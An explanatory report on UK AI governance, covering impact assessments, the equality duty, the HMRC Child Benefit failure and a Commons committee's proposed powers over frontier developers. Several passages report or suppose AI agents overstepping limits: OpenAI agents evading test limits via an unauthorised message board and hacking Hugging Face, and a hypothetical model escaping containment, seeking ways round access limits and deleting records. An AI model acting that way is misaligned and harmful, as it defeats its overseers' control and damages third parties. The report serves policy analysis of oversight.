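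A DPIA must describe what the organisation plans to do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people, and explain how the organisation will deal with them. Beyond privacy risks, the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* mentions discrimination, financial loss, physical harm and losing access to services. A thorough DPIA therefore comes close to a general AI impact assessment, but only if the system uses personal data. Software that controls a water company's pumps, for example, may not need one.

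The organisation remains responsible for the assessment even if it pays a consultant to write it. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice, but it can overrule the advice if it records its reasons. It should also seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate. It does not have to publish the assessment, though the ICO describes publication as good practice.

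If a high risk remains after the organisation has done what it can, it must send the assessment to the Commission and wait. The ICO promises an answer within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, not counting any time spent waiting for missing information. The Commission can then give advice, issue a warning, or restrict or ban the planned use. These powers are a partial exception to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' finding that regulators cannot stop an AI system before release, because they apply to one organisation's use of data and would not keep a product off the market.

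The weakness is that organisations score their own risks. An organisation that rates the remaining risk as moderate has no duty to consult anybody, and outsiders may never see the assessment. The Commission can fine an organisation that skips a compulsory assessment up to £8.7 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it rarely fines anyone. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024-25*, counted two fines under the UK GDPR that year for breaches of any kind, compared with more than 200 in both Germany and Spain. Cases ending in a reprimand fell from 31 to nine.

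### The public sector equality duty

Public bodies also have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies* applies this duty to decisions to buy or use AI. The duty binds councils, government departments, hospitals and regulators, among others. It binds an ordinary company only when the company carries out a public function.

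In England, the law does not require a public body to write an equality impact assessment. Many write one anyway, because a judge may later want evidence that they considered equality properly. As with other due-regard duties, a body that has done this can still go ahead with its plan.

The courts have sometimes enforced the duty strictly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The force had written a DPIA, but the court found it inadequate and found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse.

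Few people affected by an AI system can take a public body to the Court of Appeal, and many public bodies struggle to examine the systems they have bought. Research with councils by the equality regulator, the EHRC, found some good practice, but also that a lack of transparency about how AI systems worked limited councils' ability to consider the systems' effects on equality (*AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns*, 2023).

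### The transparency standard for government

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool, then publish on the government's website. Ministers made the standard compulsory for central government departments in 2024 as a matter of policy, so a department that ignores it does not breach a statutory duty.

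Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told peers in February 2025 that the first phase of the mandate included local authorities, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages bodies outside central government to take part. It also lets them withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system. This could exclude much of what the public would want to know about a fraud detector.

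Departments had published only six records by the spring of 2024, then added 53 in the following year, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that the total had reached 125 by April 2026. An unofficial count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies by August.

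It is harder to know how many records are missing. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year. This excludes departments' arm's-length bodies, tools adopted after March, and any tools that departments had failed to identify.

Published records can also be of little use. Australia has required national government bodies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

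### Lord Clement-Jones's bill

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted to make both transparency records and impact assessments statutory duties. An earlier attempt, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL]* (2021), did not become law. He introduced a fuller version, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, in September 2024.

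The bill covers public authorities in England and Wales, and any technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". It therefore includes tools that only advise officials, and a supplier could not avoid it by arguing that its product was too simple to count as AI. It excludes national security systems and software that automates a calculation people could do by hand and fully understand. It would apply only to systems that an authority developed or bought at least six months after it became law, so a council could keep using an older tool without assessing it under the bill.

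An authority would have to complete a transparency record before "use or procurement" of a system. The record would describe the system, the reasons for using it, and how people would oversee it. The authority would then have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before deployment. Ministers would set the form in regulations, which both Houses would have to approve, but the bill lists what the form must require:

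- a detailed description of the system
- its benefits and its risks to privacy, safety and the authority's own staff
- the steps taken to reduce those risks
- independent outside scrutiny of whether the system is accurate and works
- a test for bias

The outside scrutiny is the biggest change from a DPIA, which an organisation can write by itself. The authority would have to publish the assessment within 30 days of knowing the results and update it whenever the system's functionality or scope changed.

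Before using the system, the authority would have to announce on a public register that software would make or help make the decision, and arrange to give the people affected a personalised explanation. It would keep logs, normally for five years, and record whether officials followed each recommendation. It could not use a system if the supplier's contract or technology prevented proper monitoring. People could challenge decisions through an independent dispute service.

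The bill does not specify what should happen after a bad assessment. If an outside expert found that a tool was inaccurate, the council would have to publish the finding but could still use the tool. The bill also names no regulator and sets no penalties. Its effect would come mainly from publicity and from published assessments that people could use as evidence if they sued under existing law.

### Burden and daily changes

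Viscount Camrose, by now speaking for the Conservative opposition, supported the bill's aims but called it too prescriptive. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) records the debate that December. Camrose argued that reassessing a system after every update was impractical because systems "often change daily", and wanted to limit the duty to significant changes. He also thought a detailed assessment before purchase would slow pilot projects, and suggested that public bodies should instead have due regard to the White Paper's five principles.

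The text is less demanding than Camrose implied. Only the transparency record could be due before purchase, while the full assessment could wait until deployment. A routine security fix would probably not change a system's functionality, so it would not require an update. But it is hard to tell which changes affect functionality in a tool built on a large language model. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out that developers regularly replace these models and that a new version can give quite different answers to the same question. A council might not know that its system had changed, let alone whether the change was significant.

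Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired the panel designing the government's new digital centre, was worried about staff. She said she understood that a similar scheme in Canada had been "very heavy and difficult" to implement and had required extensive training. Clement-Jones replied that he had based the bill on the Canadian directive and that it was "perfectly practical". He did not answer the point about daily changes, but said he looked forward to debating the definitions in committee.

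The minister, Baroness Jones, had "reservations", arguing that the transparency standard already overlapped considerably with an impact assessment, since its template includes questions about risks and alternatives, and that data protection law covered most of the rest. She was partly right about the paperwork, but the template does not require an outsider to test the system, and DPIAs can stay private. Clement-Jones warned that the government would "reap the whirlwind" if it relied on the standard and on weakened data protection rules.

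Nobody tabled an amendment, so the debate on definitions never took place. The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025 and sent it to the Commons, where it went no further. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 29th Apr 2026* (2026) shows that it was not among the Acts that received Royal Assent on the last day of the session. As a private member's bill, it could not carry over to the next session. The Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* reports that a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP supported a new call for regulation in September 2026.

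### Risk assessments at work

Lord Knight, a Labour peer, asked why the bill covered only public authorities when private companies were also using software to hire, manage and fire people. Clement-Jones was sympathetic, but said the government had reservations about his limited bill and would have more about a broader one.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, had already drafted a law for workplaces. Its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, published in April 2024, would require employers to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment before using AI for "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on workers, employees or jobseekers. This test resembles the one in data protection law.

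The main difference is that the TUC's draft would require an employer to consult its workers or their union about the system, using the assessment as a basis. An employer writing a DPIA should normally seek workers' views too, but can decide not to if it records a good reason. Consultation can identify risks that managers might not think to include. For example, warehouse staff may know that a tool that times their breaks will penalise people with certain medical conditions.

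The TUC draft, a campaign document with no legal force, covers private and public employers, whereas the Clement-Jones bill covers only public authorities. The draft would protect people only as workers or jobseekers, not as tenants or benefit claimants. It would also give workers rights to an explanation and to have a person reconsider a decision.

### A council buys a fraud-detection tool

Many councils have used software to decide which benefit claims to check most closely. Cherwell District Council, in Oxfordshire, describes one system in an equality assessment. It immediately scores each new claim for housing benefit or council tax reduction as low, medium or high risk, and people with high-risk claims have to provide more evidence. Citing research by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Clement-Jones told peers that councils had secretly given fraud risk scores to about 540,000 benefit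 applicants.

Suppose another English council buys a similar tool, which a software company has trained on past cases. The council receives 10,000 claims a year, including 2,000 from disabled people. In a trial on last year's claims, the tool marks 1,000 as high risk, including 400 from disabled people. Only 50 of the 1,000 turn out to be wrong or fraudulent. The other 950 claimants would have had to find extra documents, and some would have waited longer for their money.

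The council needs a data protection impact assessment before it starts, because the tool affects access to a benefit. The assessment should cover how the tool uses claimants' data, whether random checks would work as well, and how a delay could affect someone who is behind on the rent. To reduce that risk, the council might promise to check documents within five days. If it thinks the risk is still high, it must consult the Information Commission; otherwise, it can go ahead without telling anyone.

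The equality duty, by contrast, requires the council to consider why the tool flags 20% of disabled claimants but 7.5% of others, and whether it could catch fraud in a fairer way. Perhaps the tool treats an irregular income as suspicious, and disabled people are more likely to have one. The council can answer these questions only if it has run the trial and recorded which claimants are disabled. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* includes questions to help councils with both duties. medConfidential (2020), a campaign group on the use of personal data, wrote that equality assessments for tools of this kind were "not routinely produced or available".

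| Regime | What it would demand of the council | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | A DPIA before use, and consultation with the Commission if a high risk remains | In force |
| Equality duty | Due regard to the tool's effects on disabled people and other groups, before and during use | In force |
| Transparency standard | A published record, which the council is only encouraged to write | Policy |
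| Clement-Jones bill | A transparency record, a published assessment with outside scrutiny and a bias test, five years of logs, and explanations for claimants | Not law; fell in 2026 |
| TUC draft bill | Nothing for claimants; an assessment if the council used AI to make high-risk decisions about its own staff | Proposal only |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nothing, because these concern the developer's model | Voluntary |

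Under the Clement-Jones bill, the council would have had to publish the gap between 20% and 7.5% if the bias test had found it. The logs could also have provided evidence of whether officials were really overseeing the tool. If they had followed its recommendation in 998 of 1,000 cases, a claimant would have had good reason to doubt that they were using their own judgement.

The bill would not necessarily have meant writing two separate assessments. Under Article 35, a public body carrying out its official tasks does not have to repeat a DPIA if it has already completed one as part of a general impact assessment required by law. Ministers could have designed a single form for both.

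### Do assessments change decisions?

The evidence is mostly case studies and official inquiries, none of which compares similar projects with and without an assessment. It is also probably skewed towards failures, because a tool that harms thousands of people attracts journalists and auditors, while the public may never hear about a bad tool that a council abandons because of an assessment.

Bonner (2023), in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, describes the data protection regulator's inquiry into benefit algorithms at 11 councils, chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. The regulator also consulted software suppliers and the Department for Work and Pensions. It found no evidence of harm and concluded that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision. But Bonner gives no error rates, and the conclusion about human involvement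 was the regulator's "understanding" rather than a measured result. The article advises councils only to "consider" a DPIA, although the regulator's own list requires one for decisions about benefits that rely on automation.

An assessment can find a problem without stopping the project. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions analysed a machine-learning model that flags possibly fraudulent claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the Guardian, the analysis found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability and nationality, among other characteristics. The department kept using the model, arguing that people still made the final decisions.

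The most detailed British case is a failure at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. Parents can lose the benefit if they leave the country for too long, so HMRC matched its records against Home Office data on air travel to find parents who had done so. This data matching was not obviously AI, but the same assessment rules apply.

HMRC knew that the travel data was unreliable because, for instance, it included people who had planned a trip and then cancelled. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain, and dropped many such cases before contacting anyone, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments.

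HMRC had also written a DPIA. It identified the risk that travel data would wrongly suggest a family had emigrated, but rated this risk "remote" and "tolerable", and the potential harm "minimal". The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* reports that the travel data was wrong in 46% of cases in the pilot. The rating might have been easier to defend if officials were relying on the employment check to catch most errors.

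HMRC then moved that check from the start of an enquiry to the end, after the family had received a letter. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC had to use temporary staff for the wider rollout in August 2025 and thought the check was too complicated for them to do at the start. Data protection law requires a review when the risk changes, and removing the main protection against a known error seems to be such a change.

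HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). By the end of November it had confirmed that almost 15,000 of the families were entitled to the money and had found only 1,019 incorrect claims, or 4.3%. These outcome figures come from Briefly's *HMRC accepted ‘tolerable’ risk of harm in child benefit fraud crackdown*, a summary of a news report. HMRC had promised in the DPIA to hold weekly meetings to spot problems. In June 2026 the National Audit Office criticised HMRC for weak risk management and for not considering the effect on claimants, in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

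The Open Rights Group also blames the regulator for failing to intervene before or after the harm occurred. But because HMRC had rated the risk so low, it probably had no duty to consult the regulator beforehand. HMRC later apologised, backdated the payments and restarted the scheme in March with few cases at a time, according to a letter published by UK Parliament.

Canada's 2019 directive requires federal departments to answer a standard questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring heavier duties, such as outside review or a final decision by a human, which are meant to make a bad result harder to ignore. Neither Lane-Fox nor Clement-Jones told the Lords how often this process had led a department to change or drop a system, so their disagreement about whether it was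 worth the effort remained unresolved.

Canadian departments still assess their own systems, and an optimistic official could score a system's risk too low. But departments have to publish the results, so outsiders can challenge them. HMRC's "remote" rating became public only through freedom of information law, after families had lost their payments.

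## The statutory powers MPs and peers are asking for

Unlike HMRC, which had a legal duty to assess its plans for Child Benefit, frontier developers have no legal duty to test their models for dangerous capabilities. On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps of this kind and recommends ways to fill them.

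The committee has eleven members, seven of them Labour. Ministers are due to reply in January 2027.

### How the inquiry began

MPs' concern grew after an accident in July, when several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September, asking what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

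The business committee took evidence on 13 October from witnesses including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, executives from four developers, AISI's director and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). One former OpenAI researcher said that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, 2026).

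Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, complained the next day of "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. He added that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Both remarks appear in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report, the first of a series, five weeks later.

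### Ten gaps

The committee identified the gaps in the table. The powers, and who would hold them, are inferred from those gaps, and a bill could arrange them differently.

| Gap | Position in December 2026 | Power that would fill it | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each developer sets its own | Thresholds in regulations | Ministers, with Parliament's approval |
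| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with AISI | Right to demand a model and time to test it | Regulator, using AISI's testers |
| Independent verification | Developers usually choose their evaluators | Right to appoint evaluators and see their full results | Regulator |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on developers | Duty to report within a deadline | Regulator |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | Wider protection and an official body to tell | Regulator and employment tribunals |
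| Internal use, training and containment | No specific rules | Minimum safeguards and inspections | Regulator |
| Safety evidence before release | Voluntary | Duty to submit evidence | Regulator |
| Irreversible release | No specific rules | Extra conditions before a developer publishes a model's weights | Regulator |
| Power to stop | No general power over frontier models | Orders to restrict, suspend or withdraw a model | Regulator, with a right of appeal |
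| Liability and redress | Contracts, negligence and product liability law | Clearer liability for developers | Courts |

### Knowing what a model can do

A company's safety policy often includes a capability threshold, a point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers with such thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Because the policies differ, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, xAI relies heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the others.

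The committee argues that the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. This is hard to dispute in principle, since the people exposed to a risk have no vote in a company's decisions. Agreeing on thresholds for acceptable risk would be harder. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

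Even an agreed threshold can take many tests to check. Ministers might decide that a safeguard should fail no more than once in every 1,000 attempts to get round it. A safeguard that fails exactly that often has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts without failing. Testers would need roughly 3,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so even 3,000 attempts without a failure might be falsely reassuring.

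Testers cannot do any of this without access to the model. In 2024, Onwurah's committee, then under an earlier chair, reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. A statutory right of access would have to guarantee enough time, technical documents and a version with the safeguards switched off, all of which AISI now negotiates for. Each new way of accessing an unreleased model would also give thieves another target, so AISI would need security as good as the developer's.

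Independent verification means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims, including those about its staff and procedures that testing the model could not settle. On 30 November Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A company may have good reasons to hide some details, such as a weakness it has not yet fixed. But if the regulator could read the unredacted version, the public would not have to rely on the company's own account.

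Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. They would see far more than visitors do, but they might also come to share the company's view of what is normal. Evaluators who depend on developers for their next contract have a similar problem. The law could reduce it by letting the regulator choose the evaluator and charge the developer for the work.

The difficulty with incident reports is deciding what counts as an incident. Before the October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask companies whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Engineers can recognise unauthorised copying fairly easily, but they may be unable to tell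 deception from a mistake, because models often state things that are false.

The reports would also have to reach the right people, but under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as introduced, no incident data would have gone to AISI. The Bill's reporting criteria were also based on the damage to a service rather than on how a model had failed.

Some failures will come to light only if an employee reports them. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report, among other things, a crime, a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal obligation. An engineer whose employer has broken a voluntary promise about testing may have no legal breach to report, and would have to argue that the model endangers people. No regulator is clearly responsible for hearing such a complaint. Filling the other gaps would partly fill this one, because breaking those promises would become illegal.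 But many of the best-informed engineers work in California, where British employment law generally does not protect them.

### Deciding what developers may train, use and release

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence this was speeding up development. It warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Rules that apply only from release would come too late to prevent an accident during this work.

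The committee therefore wants controls on training and internal use, and enforceable containment. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), AISI has already published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. A law could turn some of that guidance into minimum standards and have inspectors check that companies meet them. Parliament would have to define internal use. An engineer who asks an unfinished model to correct a line of code poses little danger, but a thousand agents running experiments overnight might pose a great deal. A sensible rule would probably depend on what the agents can access and whether anyone is monitoring them.

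Before release, the developer would have to produce evidence that the model was safe enough. Nuclear operators similarly submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the regulator checks for weaknesses. This puts the burden on the company, which knows the most about its product. The committee's summary uses the phrase "safety-proof evidence", but tests of a general-purpose model cannot prove that it is safe, because testers may have missed a danger.

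A duty to submit evidence does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse a release. If Parliament wanted that power, it could give the regulator a fixed period to object, much as competition authorities have when they review mergers. A month's delay might be tolerable for a major new model but would be much harder to justify for every update, and a regulator with a backlog could hold up a security fix.

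Open-weight models need separate treatment because a developer cannot withdraw them once the weights are published. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly worried about Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adopt and could become embedded across the British economy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish the weights of an advanced model, and proposed several levels of openness that depend on how safe the model has been shown to be. A regulator could, for instance, let a company sell access to a new model first and publish the weights six months later if nothing serious had gone wrong.

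An article in Tech Policy Press, written about American policy, argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish their weights. By contrast, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism", with a few companies controlling a technology that everyone else has to rent. That would be a real loss, because hospitals and researchers can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, and can examine it in ways that a closed model does not allow. The loss is easier to accept if the conditions apply only to models that have shown a specific dangerous ability, not to every model near the frontier.

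### Stopping a model and paying for the damage

The power to restrict or halt a model matters most when AISI and a developer disagree about whether it is safe. A regulator would need several kinds of order, which might require a company to switch off one function, limit the model to vetted customers, suspend it for a week or withdraw it altogether. A company that runs the model on its own computers could comply within minutes.

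But withdrawing a model can also hurt people. If hospitals use it to summarise patients' notes, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment. The regulator may also have to decide whether to withdraw it before knowing what went wrong. A developer would reasonably expect a quick appeal, so Parliament would have to decide whether the model could stay on sale while a tribunal heard the case, which could matter more than the final ruling.

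Liability deals with harm that has already happened. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in September that developers can pass liability to deployers, usually through their contracts. People who suffer harm can sue for negligence, but they have to show what the developer did wrong and that this caused their loss, often without access to the model. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, they do not have to prove fault when a defective product causes injury or damages private property. However, it is unclear whether the Act covers software sold on its own, and it does not cover the loss of a job. Clearer rules would help with ordinary harms but would do less about a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and the threat of a lawsuit might not change developers' behaviour enough.

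### Why AISI would not be the regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's reasoning favours giving these powers to a separate regulator, even though AISI already has the testers. The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talented people, and wants to protect both. It also stresses that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the government must make the decisions about risk. A separate regulator would give the orders, using evidence supplied by AISI.

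In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch similarly finds out why an aircraft crashed, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Pilots may speak more freely to an investigator whose job is not to punish them. AISI also has other reasons to stay out of enforcement. If it could block releases, it would have to defend its tests in court against the companies that had given it access. It also runs dangerous experiments, as its accident in July showed, and a separate regulator could supervise those too. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

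Separating AISI from the regulator would only partly protect that trust. If companies knew the regulator could demand AISI's findings, they would have much the same reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator. Parliament could let AISI keep some research findings confidential, but it could hardly let it keep quiet about a serious danger.

Staffing is another problem, because few people understand frontier models and the companies want to hire them too. With so few experts, public and company roles can overlap, as in a case Onwurah raised in her September letter. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". A new regulator would need strict rules on such appointments, which would make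 recruitment even harder.

### Five approaches to digital risk

The committee does not think a regulator alone would be enough, and describes five approaches that might have to work together. The attack on Hugging Face shows what each might add.

Targeted laws deal with known risks. A rule on containment might have prevented the attack, if its drafters had thought of unauthorised message boards. A general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would also cover dangers that nobody had listed. British workplace law has worked like this since 1974. Employers must protect their staff so far as is reasonably practicable, and cannot excuse a dangerous machine by pointing out that no rule mentions it. The drawback is uncertainty, because courts and inspectors have had decades to establish what a reasonable factory owner does, whereas good practice in AI can change within months.

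The committee's third approach, a digital rights framework, would give people protections and remedies. This would do little for Hugging Face but could help Ms Smith, the government's hypothetical job applicant. The committee would also criminalise the misuse of models to cause harm. That would cover someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, but if nobody told the OpenAI agents to attack a website, it is not obvious who committed the crime. The last approach is international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure one.

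It calls on the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Without one, a developer could face overlapping duties after a single accident under cyber security, data protection and frontier AI law, each with a different deadline.

### From training to withdrawal

In this hypothetical example, a London company plans a new frontier model after Parliament has filled all ten gaps. The dates and thresholds are invented because ministers would have to set the real ones.

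In January the company tells the regulator that it is about to start training a model and explains how it will contain the model. By April its engineers are using an unfinished version to write code. One night this version finds an unguarded connection and posts a message on an outside website. Nobody is harmed, but the company must report the incident within three days. The regulator tells the company to close the connection and keep the logs, and warns other developers.

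In July the company submits its safety evidence, claiming that the model's safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to get help with a cyber attack. AISI makes 3,000 attempts for the regulator and succeeds 30 times, which means the safeguards fail 1% of the time, ten times the rate the company claimed. In 2026 the company could have launched the model anyway, but here the regulator objects. The company spends two months improving the safeguards, AISI finds no failures in another 3,000 attempts, and the model goes on sale in October.

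The company also wants to publish the weights. The regulator makes it wait six months, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards by retraining it.

In November an employee tells the regulator that the company left two similar episodes out of its April report. The law protects her from dismissal. The regulator obtains the logs, finds that the model sometimes looks for ways round limits on its access, and orders the company to stop selling it as an agent. Ordinary chatbot customers can keep using the model.

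The developer is slow to comply, and in December an AI agent at a delivery firm deletes another business's records. The regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model, giving hospitals two weeks to switch to another. The business that lost its records sues, and the developer cannot avoid liability by relying on a contract that makes the delivery firm responsible for everything. If the developer had published the model's weights in October, it could have switched off only its own copies.

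### What developers and sceptics say

Not all developers oppose new rules. Burnham told Byrne that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. But people who want governments to intervene may not accept a British regulator that can stop a launch. Byrne's complaint of disarray suggests that companies had not agreed on what they would accept.

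A sceptic can fairly object that much of the evidence for extreme risks is expert opinion. In October, for example, MPs heard that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity, according to Koopman. Nobody can measure such a probability or write it into regulations. AISI's warning to Burnham was also heavily qualified.

This objection has more force against a power to block releases than against powers to require access to models and incident reports. Access and reporting would produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing, at a fairly modest cost to companies. Blocking a release could cost a developer far more, and needs stronger evidence. Parliament could therefore create the access and reporting powers first, though it would then be relying on developers' restraint if tests revealed something serious.

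In the June debate, Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His objection is weaker against a body that supervises only frontier developers, because no existing regulator has that job.

The committee answers the concern about growth by arguing that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. It cites estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. This could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The estimates do not measure how much of that gain depends on regulation. It is plausible that regulation would increase adoption by building trust, particularly after an accident, but people also adopt plenty of technology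 they do not trust.

### Emergency shutdown powers

Two proposals from September 2026 are simpler than the committee's. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer behind the bill on public sector algorithms, proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems if national security was threatened. Kelly reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

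The amendment would fill only one of the ten gaps, the power to stop, and only in an emergency. Ministers would still have no right to test a model beforehand, so they might learn of the danger too late. Closing a data centre could also disrupt banks, shops and hospitals that rely on it but are unconnected to the dangerous system, and an agent running in several places might carry on elsewhere.

Some in the industry welcomed the aim but thought a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because British firms would still depend on foreign technology. The switch could make that dependence more obvious, since turning off a foreign model might also turn off the services built on it.

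### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly for a new law but gives the bill lower priority than those of MPs who won the ballot. The second reading was set for Friday 13 November.

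Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They made up about one in twenty members of the two Houses, which is a lot for such a radical measure but far too few to pass it without the government's support.

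The government refused, saying the bill was not the "right approach", MLex reported. Ministers had taken a similar view in January, when some peers called for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Liz Lloyd, then a junior technology minister, replied that Britain had to embrace AI strategically to protect itself from the harms that more advanced forms could cause, according to MLex. Britain may struggle to defend itself without capable AI against attackers who have it, but it could use AI to defend its networks without building superintelligence. The minister's argument therefore does not rule out a narrow ban.

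Supporters of a ban have a reasonable objection to the committee's more gradual approach. If a system far beyond human ability escaped control, a power to withdraw it would be useless and no court could award adequate compensation, so the only safe time to act is before such a system exists.

Inspectors would then need a warning sign they could check during development, such as the amount of computing power used or the share of research a company had handed over to AI. The committee's proposed controls on training could use the same signs. A regulator with the power to pause a training run would have to prove only that the company had crossed a limit or lost the ability to supervise the work, not that the finished model would be superintelligent.

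## Whether Britain can bind foreign developers on its own

A British regulator could pause a training run in London but not in California or Beijing. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and ministers now give this as their main reason for not making pre-release testing compulsory.

### The case against acting alone

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the argument on the BBC on 6 December 2026. Put together from Constantin and Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

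1. The companies that build frontier models are in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to slow or steer their work.
2. If Britain alone made independent testing a legal duty, some of those companies might keep their models out of Britain.
3. Britain needs the models, partly to defend itself against other people's use of AI, so it would lose more than it gained from the duty.
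4. Britain should therefore seek common rules with other countries instead of legislating by itself.

Reynolds said the challenge would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He did not estimate how likely that was or what it would cost.

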